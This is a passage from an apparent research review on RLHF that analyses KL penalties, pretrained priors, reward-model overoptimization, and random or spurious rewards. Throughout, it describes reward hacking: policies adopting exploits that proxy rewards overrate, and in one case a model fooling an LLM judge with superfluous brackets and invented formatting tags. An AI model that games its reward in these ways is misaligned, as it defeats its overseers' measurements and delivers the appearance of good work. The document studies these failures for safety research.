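Training with β = 0.5 adds 6 percentage points for the weak starting model and 46 for the strong one, an interaction of +40. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 93 points for the weak model and 24 for the strong one, an interaction of −69. In log-odds, the interaction is zero in both cases. So two groups that measured only percentages could observe the same law and report opposite findings, one that a good starting model amplifies the effect of optimization and the other that it dampens it.

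The right scale depends on what the group wants to know. Users experience failures as a rate, and a safety case has to be about rates. Log-odds are better here for finding out how the causes work, because the formula predicts that their effects add on that scale, so if they don't, one of the formula's assumptions has failed. An interaction is easier to interpret when the effect reverses. If a weaker penalty raises failure with one starting model and lowers it with another, the interaction remains on any scale that keeps the order of the results.

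Log-odds are harder to measure when the rate is near zero. If a researcher samples 1,000 responses and finds no exploit, the true rate could plausibly be 0.3% or one in a billion. These rates differ by only about 0.3 percentage points, but their log-odds are −5.8 and −20.7.

### A good answer and a better-paid exploit

For reward hacking the comparison is between two responses that the reward model likes, a good answer and an exploit to which it wrongly gives a higher score. Let Δ be the difference in score. When one optimal probability is divided by the other, *Z* cancels:

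$$\log \frac{\pi^*(\text{exploit})}{\pi^*(\text{good})} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{exploit})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{good})} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

Take Δ = 0.5, and suppose the reference model gives the exploit once for every 1,000 good answers or once for every 10. The strong penalty is β = 0.1 and the weak one β = 0.05. Then Δ/β is 5 or 10, and the exploit's share of the two responses at the optimum is:

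| Exploit's share at the optimum | Prior ratio 1:1000 | Prior ratio 1:10 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 12.9% | 93.7% |
| β = 0.05 | 95.7% | 99.95% |

The exploit stays in the minority only when the penalty is strong and the exploit starts out rare. Taken strictly, the weak-optimization explanation predicts good behaviour whenever the penalty is strong, and the prior explanation predicts it whenever the exploit starts out rare. The first is therefore wrong about the cell with a strong penalty and a common exploit, and the second is wrong about the cell with a weak penalty and a rare exploit. The explanations disagree about these two cells and are both right about the other two.

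The last section called this pattern jointly necessary, but that description depends on where the chosen levels fall relative to the point at which the exploit takes over. If the exploit were a hundred times rarer in both models, the ratios would be 1:100,000 and 1:1,000. The exploit's share would then be 0.15% and 12.9% with the strong penalty, and 18.1% and 95.7% with the weak one. It would win only with the weak penalty and the 1:1,000 ratio, so either safeguard would appear to be sufficient. The mechanism is the same in both designs, since halving β adds 5 to the log-odds of the exploit and a hundredfold increase in its prior ratio adds 4.6.

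So an experiment on these two causes should estimate slopes. On the log-odds scale, the formula predicts that a tenfold increase in the prior ratio has the same effect at every β, and that the effect of 1/β is proportional to Δ. The prior ratio should hardly matter within the range tested if the strict weak-optimization explanation is right, and β should hardly matter if the strict prior explanation is right. Identifying which cause protected an actual chatbot also requires knowing how rare its exploits were before RL and how much more reward they earned, and developers seldom publish either.

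### Equal β and equal distance

The formula describes the end of a perfect optimization. Actual training stops early, and the evidence on what the penalty does along the way begins with Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked in the InstructGPT setting but let the 6-billion-parameter reward model from that project stand in for human judgement. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then trained policies against the proxies and followed the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The RL runs fitted the curve

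$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with constants *a* and *b* that depend, among other things, on the size of the reward model. The gold score rises, peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing.

When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance along the same curve, much as stopping it early would have. At a given distance, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score but no measurable gain in gold score, so the researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other RL experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

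*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar result for image generators. A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed similar reward hacking once they reached comparable rewards. The comparison was qualitative, based on images with missing backgrounds and repeated styles.

If this holds generally, β only controls how far the policy moves from the pretrained model, and the weak-optimization explanation is better stated in terms of that distance. A crossed study should then compare runs at equal β, to see what happens under one recipe, and also at equal distance, to see what the policy picks up for a given amount of movement. The two comparisons can disagree. In the four-cell example, the KL divergence at β = 0.1 is 0.5 where the exploit is rare and 2.0 where it is common. At β = 0.05 the order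 reverses, with 6.4 for the rare exploit and 2.4 for the common one, because the policy must move further to adopt a rarer exploit.

An old technique makes the second comparison easier. Lambert recounts that the first RLHF project on language models set a target divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it. A controller raised β when the policy had drifted too far and lowered it when the policy had drifted too little, by at most 2% per update. Runs with different seeds then ended at about the same divergence.

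The comparison is reliable only within one training algorithm. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is only about 10 for 60,000 draws. RL needed far more divergence for the same improvement. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, or change its behaviour substantially through a small, targeted shift.

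The same experiments weakly test the prior explanation. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less from training. This suggests that a more capable starting model does not by itself make overoptimization come earlier. But the researchers compared only two sizes from one family, and the prior explanation concerns how often a policy produces an exploit before training, which they neither set nor measured.

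### Training runs with the same optimum

One prediction of the formula is easy to check. Suppose that every few hundred steps the developers replace the reference model with the current policy, so that the penalty starts again from zero. If each round of training reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the probabilities by another exp(*r*/β). After *k* rounds the policy is

$$\pi^{(k)}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

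which is exactly the optimum of a single run with penalty β/*k*. Resetting the reference should therefore give the same result as weakening the penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the reference model during training worked better than lowering the penalty strength β. They trained models to summarize forum posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In theory, a run of Pythia 1B with β = 0.3 and five resets should match a run with β = 0.06 and no resets. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed β that they tried did as well. They also tried keeping the original reference model and lowering β to β/*i* in round *i*, which has the same theoretical optimum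 in every round as resetting. This schedule beat a fixed β but still fell short of the resets.

The gold model rated Pythia 1B's summaries above the human-written ones 62.2% of the time with a tuned, fixed penalty and 78.1% of the time with resets. Resets also helped Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but not Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scored 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path training takes. In each round the reward rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flat region, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. The proxy also becomes more accurate on the policy's own responses there, so the next round starts with a better reward signal. Their evidence is a run in which gradient size, flatness and proxy accuracy moved together, a correlation that suggests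 this explanation but doesn't establish it.

Whatever the cause, the result limits what Gao and colleagues' finding can support. The gold score may well follow one curve across runs that differ only in a fixed β, but resets put training on a different and better curve. A single number therefore can't describe how hard the model was optimized. A group that crosses β with the pretrained model should use the same algorithm and schedule in every cell.

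The formula also assumes that the model can represent π\*. With a right-or-wrong reward and a very small β, the ideal policy spreads its probability over all the right answers in the proportions of the reference model. A language model can much more easily memorize one right answer, making each successive token nearly certain. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β pushes training towards such collapsed policies, though the argument yields only a qualitative prediction. If it is right, the final mix of good answers and exploits at small β may depend less on the prior ratio and more on which response each run happens to converge on, so the weak-penalty cells would need the most seeds.

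### Behaviour too rare to reinforce

The formula fails most clearly for responses that are rare under the reference model. It gives some weight to every response with a reference probability above zero, but RL can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. The best measurements of this come from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles and so could set the prior.

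In a typical puzzle, the player has a key and a hammer and must open a chest. The key normally works four times in five, but in a small share of games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better bet. The researchers wrote all 9 million games in the pretraining corpus, so they controlled how often players switched to the hammer after two failures. They also directly computed the model's probability of switching instead of counting samples, which avoids the measurement problem near zero.

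The standard recipe had no KL penalty. By the formula, the better action should then win from any starting probability above zero. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions in the corpus, 21 of 30 RL runs learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and RL cut the switch's already small starting probability by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key. Few runs learned the switch for only some of the nine puzzle rules. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none and 53 for all nine.

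The researchers' algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Whether a run learned the switch depended on how many groups containing a successful switch the starting model could be expected to produce, which the researchers could calculate before training. A run's chance of learning it was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80. The switch that no run had learned at 1 in 232 was therefore still learnable, and 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as much training.

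The switch was a behaviour the researchers wanted. An exploit that raises the proxy reward should spread in the same way, since the algorithm responds only to reward, but this experiment did not test that. If it does, rarity in the pretrained model protects strongly against an exploit while training is short, more than the formula implies, but the protection runs out as training gets longer. The prior explanation and the weak-optimization explanation would then interact, which fits the suspicion that RLHF on early chatbots was too brief to produce exploits that have emerged in later, much longer RL.

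As a rough check on a larger model, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared an image generator with a version that had gone through RL with a small KL penalty. With 128 tries per prompt, the RL version solved 20 prompts that the original did not. The original solved ten of those when given 1,024 tries, so on those ten RL had made rare successes more frequent. On the other ten, the original's successes may be even rarer, or RL may have taught the model something new.

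Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then repeated seven of their tests under twelve changes to the training recipe, for a total of 910 runs including those with the original recipe. One change was a KL penalty with β = 1, far above the 0.04 they give as a common value. With the penalty, a run needed about one and a half times as many successful groups to learn the switch. If the penalty only shifts the curve, the fitted formula implies that it lowers the chance of learning the switch from 49% to 31% when the starting model is expected to produce 35 successful groups, but by less than 2 points when it is expected to produce 5 or 200. Two research teams working with different pretrained models could therefore disagree about whether the penalty matters. The curve was also somewhat steeper under the penalty, which would be a deeper kind of interaction, but giving each recipe its own slope did not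 improve the overall fit.

Another change was to divide each attempt's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the spread of rewards in the group. This also raised the number of successful groups needed by a factor of about one and a half. Making both changes required about as many successful groups as making neither, whereas independent effects would have raised the number by a factor of about 2.25. Dividing by the spread made learning harder without the penalty and easier with it, a reversal that does not depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Part of the reason may be that the division makes the advantages 2.3 times as large in a group of four attempts with one success, so a penalty of fixed strength matters less relative to them. That does not explain why the division is harmful on its own. A paper might mention either setting only in an appendix, but an ablation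 of either one would have given the wrong sign for half of the recipes.

### Errors too large for any penalty

So far the exploit has had a fixed advantage in reward, but a real reward model makes errors of many sizes. Whether a penalty can contain them depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In the formula, an error that adds Δ to the reward and occurs with frequency *q* gets the weight *q* exp(Δ/β). If the frequency falls like a bell curve, in proportion to exp(−Δ²/2), the logarithm of the weight is Δ/β − Δ²/2. This is negative for every error larger than 2/β, so the largest errors are too rare for their extra reward to outweigh the divergence penalty. If the frequency falls only like 1/Δ³, the logarithm is Δ/β − 3 log Δ, which becomes positive for large enough errors at every β. Strengthening the penalty then only raises the size at which the extra reward outweighs it.

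Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this contrast. When the errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, the optimal policy reaches arbitrarily high true utility as the penalty is relaxed. When they are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the reference model, despite the penalty. Neither of the two safeguards in this section is reliable in the heavy-tailed case, because the damaging errors are very rare in the reference model and the penalty still fails to exclude them. Real responses have limited length and real reward models give finite scores, so real systems can only approach these limits.

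Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy tails are common in other fields. Even for present reward models, light tails are only partly reassuring. Gao and colleagues showed that the gold reward should keep rising with the proxy if the error is normally distributed or bounded, and independent of a normally distributed gold reward. In their experiments, the gold reward rose and then fell. Something besides tail thickness must therefore matter too, and perhaps the errors depend on what makes a response good.

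### Recipes without a penalty

Many developers have since stopped using the KL penalty, especially for reasoning models and agents. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up RL and that Kimi K3's training uses neither a penalty nor a reference model. In work on agents that operate a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0.

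The models stayed mostly usable without the penalty, which refutes the claim that successful RL needs a KL penalty. This is much weaker evidence against the weak-optimization explanation, that RLHF worked because the policy moved too little, since a policy can stay close to its starting point without a penalty. Lambert shows a run of OLMo 2 7B with β = 0 in which the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated. He also cites work in which RL tended to find, among the policies that solved a new task, those closest to the starting model. The optimization algorithm in Gao and colleagues' experiments also limited how far the policy could move at each step.

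The developers also changed the reward, largely replacing learned reward models with automatic checks, which Lambert considers much less prone to overoptimization. To separate the two changes one has to cross them, and Ackermann and colleagues report results that fill the four cells at two model sizes. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the final answer or from a small language model that judged the solution with the correct answer in front of it. Accuracy on held-out problems serves as the gold measure:

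| Accuracy after RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model, rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | −7.9 |
| 0.5B model, judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | +3.5 |
| 1.5B model, rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | −0.5 |
| 1.5B model, judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | +53.6 |

Dropping the penalty did no harm with the rule and even helped the smaller model, but with the judge it ruined the larger model, which had solved 37.5% of the problems before any RL. Without the penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. The researchers ran three seeds for the smaller model, and its gain from the penalty under the judge is within the noise. They did not tune β. The contrast at the larger size is too big to come from a badly chosen β alone, but the experiment should be repeated with more seeds.

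The success of penalty-free training on checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence about RLHF, where the reward is learned and people cannot write a rule for it. On a general instruction-following task with preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, Ackermann and colleagues found that a tuned KL penalty beat no penalty at all three model sizes, by 52.8% to 44.2% at 3 billion parameters. That favours the weak-optimization explanation. But their own method, which penalizes large gradients and not distance from the reference model, reached 59.2%. If the policies it trained also moved further from the reference model than the KL-penalized ones, then closeness made RLHF safe only as one way of keeping the policy where the reward model was accurate. Measuring the divergence of both sets of policies would settle this.

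## Reward accuracy against the pretrained model

One way to find out how much the pretrained model contributes is to train it with a reward that has little to do with which responses are good. RL should still improve the model if most of the gains come from pretraining, but should achieve nothing if they come from the feedback.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer against a key. Researchers can replace the program with a coin toss. Write *S*₀ for the model's score before RL, *S*_random for its score after RL on coin tosses, and *S*_correct for its score after RL on correct rewards. Then

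$$S_{\text{correct}} - S_0 = (S_{\text{random}} - S_0) + (S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{random}})$$

The uninformed gain is *S*_random − *S*₀, and the accuracy gain is *S*_correct − *S*_random. If the prior explanation holds for mathematics, a well-pretrained model will have a large uninformed gain and a small accuracy gain.

The exact solution in the last section predicts no gain from random rewards. A reward set by coin toss has the same average for every response, so the optimal policy is the reference model itself. If random rewards help, the reason must lie in how training proceeds.

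### Training on coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before RL, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, only 7.7 more than the 21.4 added by random rewards. Rewarding the starting model's most common answer added 27.1 points, and rewarding any response that put an answer in the requested box added 13.8.

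The researchers took the starting model's most common answer to each question, kept the questions where that answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched it. This "incorrect" reward added 24.1 points, but it was not the opposite of a correct one. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the truth, and that a response needs at least a readable final answer to match any label.

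The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with most of these rewards, but the Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse unless the reward was informative.

It is not obvious how rewards assigned by coin toss can teach a model anything. Under GRPO's comparison with the group average, rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 push the model towards the first and third attempts and away from the other two. The rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 are just as likely and push the opposite way, so the pushes cancel on average. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, which limits the incentive to change a token's probability in one update, breaks this symmetry by favouring behaviour that is already likely. Their main runs without clipping failed to reproduce the gain, though performance rose or fell by chance with some other seeds. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains in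 some runs where clipping never took effect, so clipping can't be necessary. They also point out that pushes that cancel on average can still change average behaviour, because the model's response to a push is not linear.

One likely behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math was writing Python code as part of the solution, although the model could not run it. It did this in 65% of responses, and 60.9% of those were correct, against 28.0% of the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, or roughly half the gain. Shao and colleagues also induced the behaviour without training, by making the model begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python". That raised accuracy by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and lowered it by 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

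If adding one sentence to the prompt can raise a model's score so much, the score before RL may be a poor baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone credits RL with improving reasoning, it should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. The same concern applies to RLHF, because GPT-3 came closer to InstructGPT when its prompt included worked examples.

### When a poor reward is enough

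Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, asked whether the results for Qwen on mathematics were part of a more general pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with correct, random, incorrect and other rewards, then tested both on three mathematics benchmarks and eight sets of logic tasks. They hypothesized that poor rewards help when the model already has the ability the task requires.

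They measured this fit with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model produces *n* responses to a problem and *c* are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a problem has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of about 96%. So pass@*k* can reveal abilities that usually don't show up in a single attempt.

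Correct rewards raised the score in all 22 pairings of model and test. Random rewards produced sizeable gains only where Wu and colleagues had judged the fit to be strong, with one exception, a gain of 8.7 points for Qwen on the logic puzzles of SynLogic. Splitting seven of their results into the two gains makes the pattern less simple:

| Model and test | Fit | Score before RL | Uninformed gain | Accuracy gain |
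|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8% | +16.7 | +13.5 |
| Qwen, Operation | strong | 27.2% | +26.4 | +28.8 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | strong | 17.2% | +13.6 | +48.8 |
| Qwen, Logic | weak | 8.0% | −1.2 | +39.6 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5% | −5.7 | +11.8 |
| Llama, Operation | strong | 60.4% | +8.8 | +6.8 |
| Llama, Logic | weak | 28.8% | −5.2 | +10.8 |

On MATH-500, replacing random rewards with correct ones raised Qwen's score by 13.5 points and Llama's by 11.8, so the interaction between model and those two rewards is only 1.7 points. Random rewards helped Qwen and hurt Llama mainly because Qwen gains more from training with either reward. A strong fit makes a poor reward useful, but an accurate reward still helps. On the Counterfactual tasks, where Qwen's fit was strong, an accurate reward added more than on any other test in the table.

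The comparison mixes differences in model family with differences in training stage, because Qwen was a base model and Llama had already gone through instruction tuning. The table in *Mirage or Method?* also gives one score per cell with no spread across seeds, which matters a lot for random rewards. The line between weak and strong fit is unclear too. On a single attempt, Qwen scored higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks where the researchers called its fit weak (45.2%), than on MATH-500, where they called it strong (40.8%).

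*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different Qwen model, gives some idea of what an accurate reward adds. The base model solved 10.0% of 120 competition problems, and an RL-trained version solved 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35% of the gain. Using the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5%. Keeping the same opening but using the base model's own most likely token at later disagreements recovered only about half. Sharpening the base model's distribution alone did not consistently improve results on these problems. So the base model could write nearly all of a successful solution, but it needed the trained model's choices at a few points.

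### The same responses for two learners

Qwen and Llama differ in pretraining text, architecture and much else. They also learn from different data in RL, because each model normally trains on its own responses. This difference in data alone might explain why random rewards help some models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers, so rewards assigned by coin toss go to fewer of them.

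Mao and colleagues removed this difference. They used two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-2 7B. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens. The later one was 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a stage that uses more curated and task-focused text. Each checkpoint wrote a fixed set of responses to arithmetic problems, the researchers assigned rewards at random, and both checkpoints then trained on both sets. For each set, the two learners received identical responses and rewards and started with identical adapters, the small added weights that training adjusts. The researchers ran 16 paired replicates of 500 updates:

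| Mean gain in accuracy, points | Responses from earlier checkpoint | Responses from later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint learns (starts at 2.5%) | +0.6 | +2.9 |
| Later checkpoint learns (starts at 13.5%) | +4.5 | +13.7 |

Within each column, coin tosses rewarded the same wrong answers for both learners, so the account in *Exploration vs Exploitation* can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more. It may still explain the difference between columns, since both learners gained more from the later checkpoint's responses. The interaction is (13.7 − 2.9) − (4.5 − 0.6) = 6.9 points. In this design, the same number also measures how much more the checkpoints gained in total from their own responses than from each other's. It could mean that the later checkpoint learns more from good responses, or that any model learns more from responses it would have written itself.

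The results behind the averages are very uneven. With the earlier checkpoint's responses, one run raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run accounts for about 66 of the 72 points gained across all 16 runs, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The evidence is better in the other column, where the best run ended at 57.0% and at least six runs must have improved to produce the average.

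The later checkpoint in the shared-response experiment also had the largest gain from random rewards in a separate scan of twelve mid-training checkpoints, each learning from its own responses. The average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points by checkpoint and exceeded 10 points at only three. The shared-response experiment therefore shows that a learner's state can matter, but not that mid-training usually lets models improve from random rewards.

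The scan also crosses reward accuracy with pretraining more cleanly than the comparisons between families do, because size and architecture stay fixed:

| Mean gain on synthetic arithmetic, points | Random reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| End of pretraining | +4.3 | +79.5 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | +26.8 | about +86 |

The interaction between the first two rows is about 75 points, so pretraining and an accurate reward were both close to necessary. Random rewards began to work in some runs after only a little more training on suitable text, but correct rewards still did far better. The random-reward runs also included a small extra loss term that the correct-reward runs lacked, but this seems unlikely to explain differences this large.

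### Ability or memory

Another possible explanation for Qwen's gains is that its pretraining data included the test questions and their answers, in which case RL might improve recall without improving mathematical ability. Wu and colleagues checked for this by giving models part of a question and asking for the rest. Given 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the remainder exactly in 21.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama.

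*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random and misleading rewards, including an inverted one that gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. According to Mao and colleagues' account of the work, only correct rewards produced lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Shao and colleagues also found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on a 2025 competition that postdated the models' training data, where the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* warns that random rewards can bring large gains on Qwen without a genuine improvement in capability.

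Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training on incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 questions became increasingly predictable to the model, while the full text became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. The researchers traced the effect to a group of middle layers and could raise or lower performance on contaminated tests by scaling the activity of particular neurons there. One step is close to circular, since they treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before RL and right afterwards, but the model may simply have learned to solve some of them.

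Contamination probably explains part of Qwen's gain on familiar benchmarks. But Wu and colleagues found no sign of it on the Operation tasks, where random rewards helped both models, and Mao and colleagues generated their own arithmetic problems. OLMo's mid-training did include similar problems, so the later checkpoint may have learned the procedure without having seen the answers. Pretraining would still have contributed in that case, and a learned procedure is more useful than memorized answers because it extends to new questions.

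### From right answers to good conduct

These results show that RL can sometimes draw out an ability with almost no help from the reward. Whether it can draw out good conduct the same way depends on the model's existing habits. Writing Python was a good habit for Qwen2.5-Math, but OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its responses and was right in only 21% of those, compared with 40% of the rest. Training with format or incorrect rewards made OLMo2-7B-SFT worse. When Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from responses containing Python, the format reward improved the model by 8.9 points and the incorrect reward by 5.5. A pretrained chat model may likewise already tend to flatter its users, in which case training that amplifies existing habits would make its conduct worse.

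Preference labels also fall somewhere between an answer key and a coin toss in accuracy. The InstructGPT reward models used for RLHF were informative but often wrong. Wu and colleagues mention earlier RLHF work in which more accurate reward models did not always produce better language models.

Mathematics therefore makes it plausible that pretraining contributed much of RLHF's success, but we can't use it to work out how much. A direct test would cross three sets of preference labels with several pretraining checkpoints and measure behaviour that the labels did not cover. The first set would keep the original labels, the second would pick the preferred response in each pair by coin toss, and the third would swap every preference. With the reward-model loss from the first section, swapping the labels turns the ideal reward *r* into −*r*, so RL would optimise for exactly the wrong behaviour.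 Inverted rewards also occur by accident, as with the reversed monitor reward in the section on planning horizon.

Shuffled labels differ from the coin tosses in *Spurious Rewards*. With unlimited data, a reward model trained on shuffled labels would score every response equally. With limited data, it would learn chance patterns, such as a slight preference for long answers, and then stay fixed while the policy exploited them. The group should therefore shuffle the labels several times and train a new reward model on each version. Adding a condition that rewards each response by a fresh coin toss would show what training does when the reward has no pattern to exploit.

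The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Original against shuffled labels at late checkpoints | Harm from inverted labels as pretraining advances |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Little difference | Decreases |
| Concept reuse | Large difference | Increases |
| Feedback teaches conduct from scratch | Same difference as at early checkpoints | Stays the same |
| Weak optimization | Little difference | Stays small |

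The predictions about inverted labels are the most useful because the two explanations predict opposite trends, so the experiment would not need to measure a small difference in effect size. If good conduct is simply a strong habit in a well-pretrained model, it should be hard to dislodge with bad feedback. If feedback selects among concepts, a model with a clearer concept of helpfulness should also be easier to train to be unhelpful.

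The group should give each checkpoint the same supervised tuning and measure its behaviour before and after RL. Using the same reward models for every checkpoint would prevent better pretraining from also making the rewards more accurate. If a reward model trained on the original labels is right 70% of the time on correctly labelled pairs held back from training, one trained on shuffled labels should be right about 50% of the time, and one trained on inverted labels about 30%. The group could also repeat Mao and colleagues' design by training two checkpoints on the same stored responses and scores.

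Some parts of conduct can be checked against something like an answer key. A program can test whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and raters can check whether a summary adds facts that the document does not contain. If the preference data include no examples of either, any improvement would have to come from a broader disposition. The model should start with middling scores on these tests, so that they can rise or fall. Mao and colleagues, for example, gave the later checkpoint 50 steps of correct or inverted rewards, followed by 450 steps of random ones. Its accuracy rose by 28.0 points on average after the correct rewards and fell by 7.7 after the inverted ones, but it had started at only about 14% and could not have fallen much further. With five runs in each condition, even the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

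## Pretrained habits against pretrained concepts

In both the prior explanation and the concept-reuse explanation, RLHF worked because of pretraining, but the two differ over good behaviour that was rare before feedback. Under the prior explanation, feedback only reinforces existing habits, so such behaviour should stay rare wherever raters did not reward it. Under concept reuse, feedback could lead the model to act on a concept in many situations at once, including some that no rater saw.

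InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in other languages looks like concept reuse, but GPT-3 may already have had some habit of following them. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to measure how often the behaviour occurred before fine-tuning and how far it spread afterwards.

### What frequency leaves open

The exact solution of the RLHF objective covers only the prompts in the training set. The objective averages the reward and the penalty over those prompts alone, so for any other prompt, every response is equally optimal. The trained model's responses to other prompts depend on how its weights link one situation to another.

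A simple model shows why two systems with the same habits can react differently to the same feedback. Let *p_c* be the probability of good behaviour on requests of kind *c*, and write its log-odds as

$$\log \frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = h_c + m_c z$$

Here *h_c* is a habit specific to that kind of request, *z* is how strongly the model acts on a general concept, and *m_c* is how much the concept bears on such requests. If *z* is zero before feedback, the starting frequencies depend only on the habits, so we can't infer *m_c* from them.

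Suppose that good behaviour starts at 5% on both cooking and legal questions, and raters judge only the cooking answers. If feedback adds 4 to the cooking habit, good behaviour rises to 74% on cooking and stays at 5% on law. If feedback instead raises *z* by 4, and *m_c* is 1 for both subjects, both rates rise to 74%. The starting rates and the results on cooking are the same in both cases, so only the results on law distinguish them.

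The natural outcome to measure is therefore breadth, the change on untrained requests divided by the change on trained ones. It is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Breadth is unreliable when the change on trained requests is small, and because it is a ratio of percentages, it has the same scale problem described in the section on penalty strength.

### Displaying a behaviour or describing it

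An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying both the pretraining text and the range of the feedback. The behaviour studied could be pointing out a false assumption in a user's question. One model is pretrained on dialogues on many subjects in which an assistant does this, with no commentary on the behaviour. Another is pretrained on essays about assistants that do it and why people value them, but no dialogues. The control model is pretrained on the same amount of unrelated text. One copy of each model then receives feedback on cooking questions only, and another receives the same number of comparisons spread over twenty subjects. The test uses legal and medical questions, which appear in neither set of feedback.

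| Pretraining text | Rate before feedback | After narrow feedback, if habits decide | After narrow feedback, if concepts decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the behaviour | High | High | High |
| Only describes it | Low | Low | High |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low |

Under both explanations, broad feedback should raise the rate in every row, which would confirm that the feedback can teach the behaviour. The explanations differ on the gap between broad and narrow feedback. Under the prior explanation, the gap is large wherever the behaviour started out rare. Under concept reuse, descriptions close the gap but unrelated text does not, so the effect of the feedback's range depends on the type of text.

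The middle row depends on a description supplying a concept without also creating a habit. The most similar experiments suggest this is hard to do.

### One per cent of the training text

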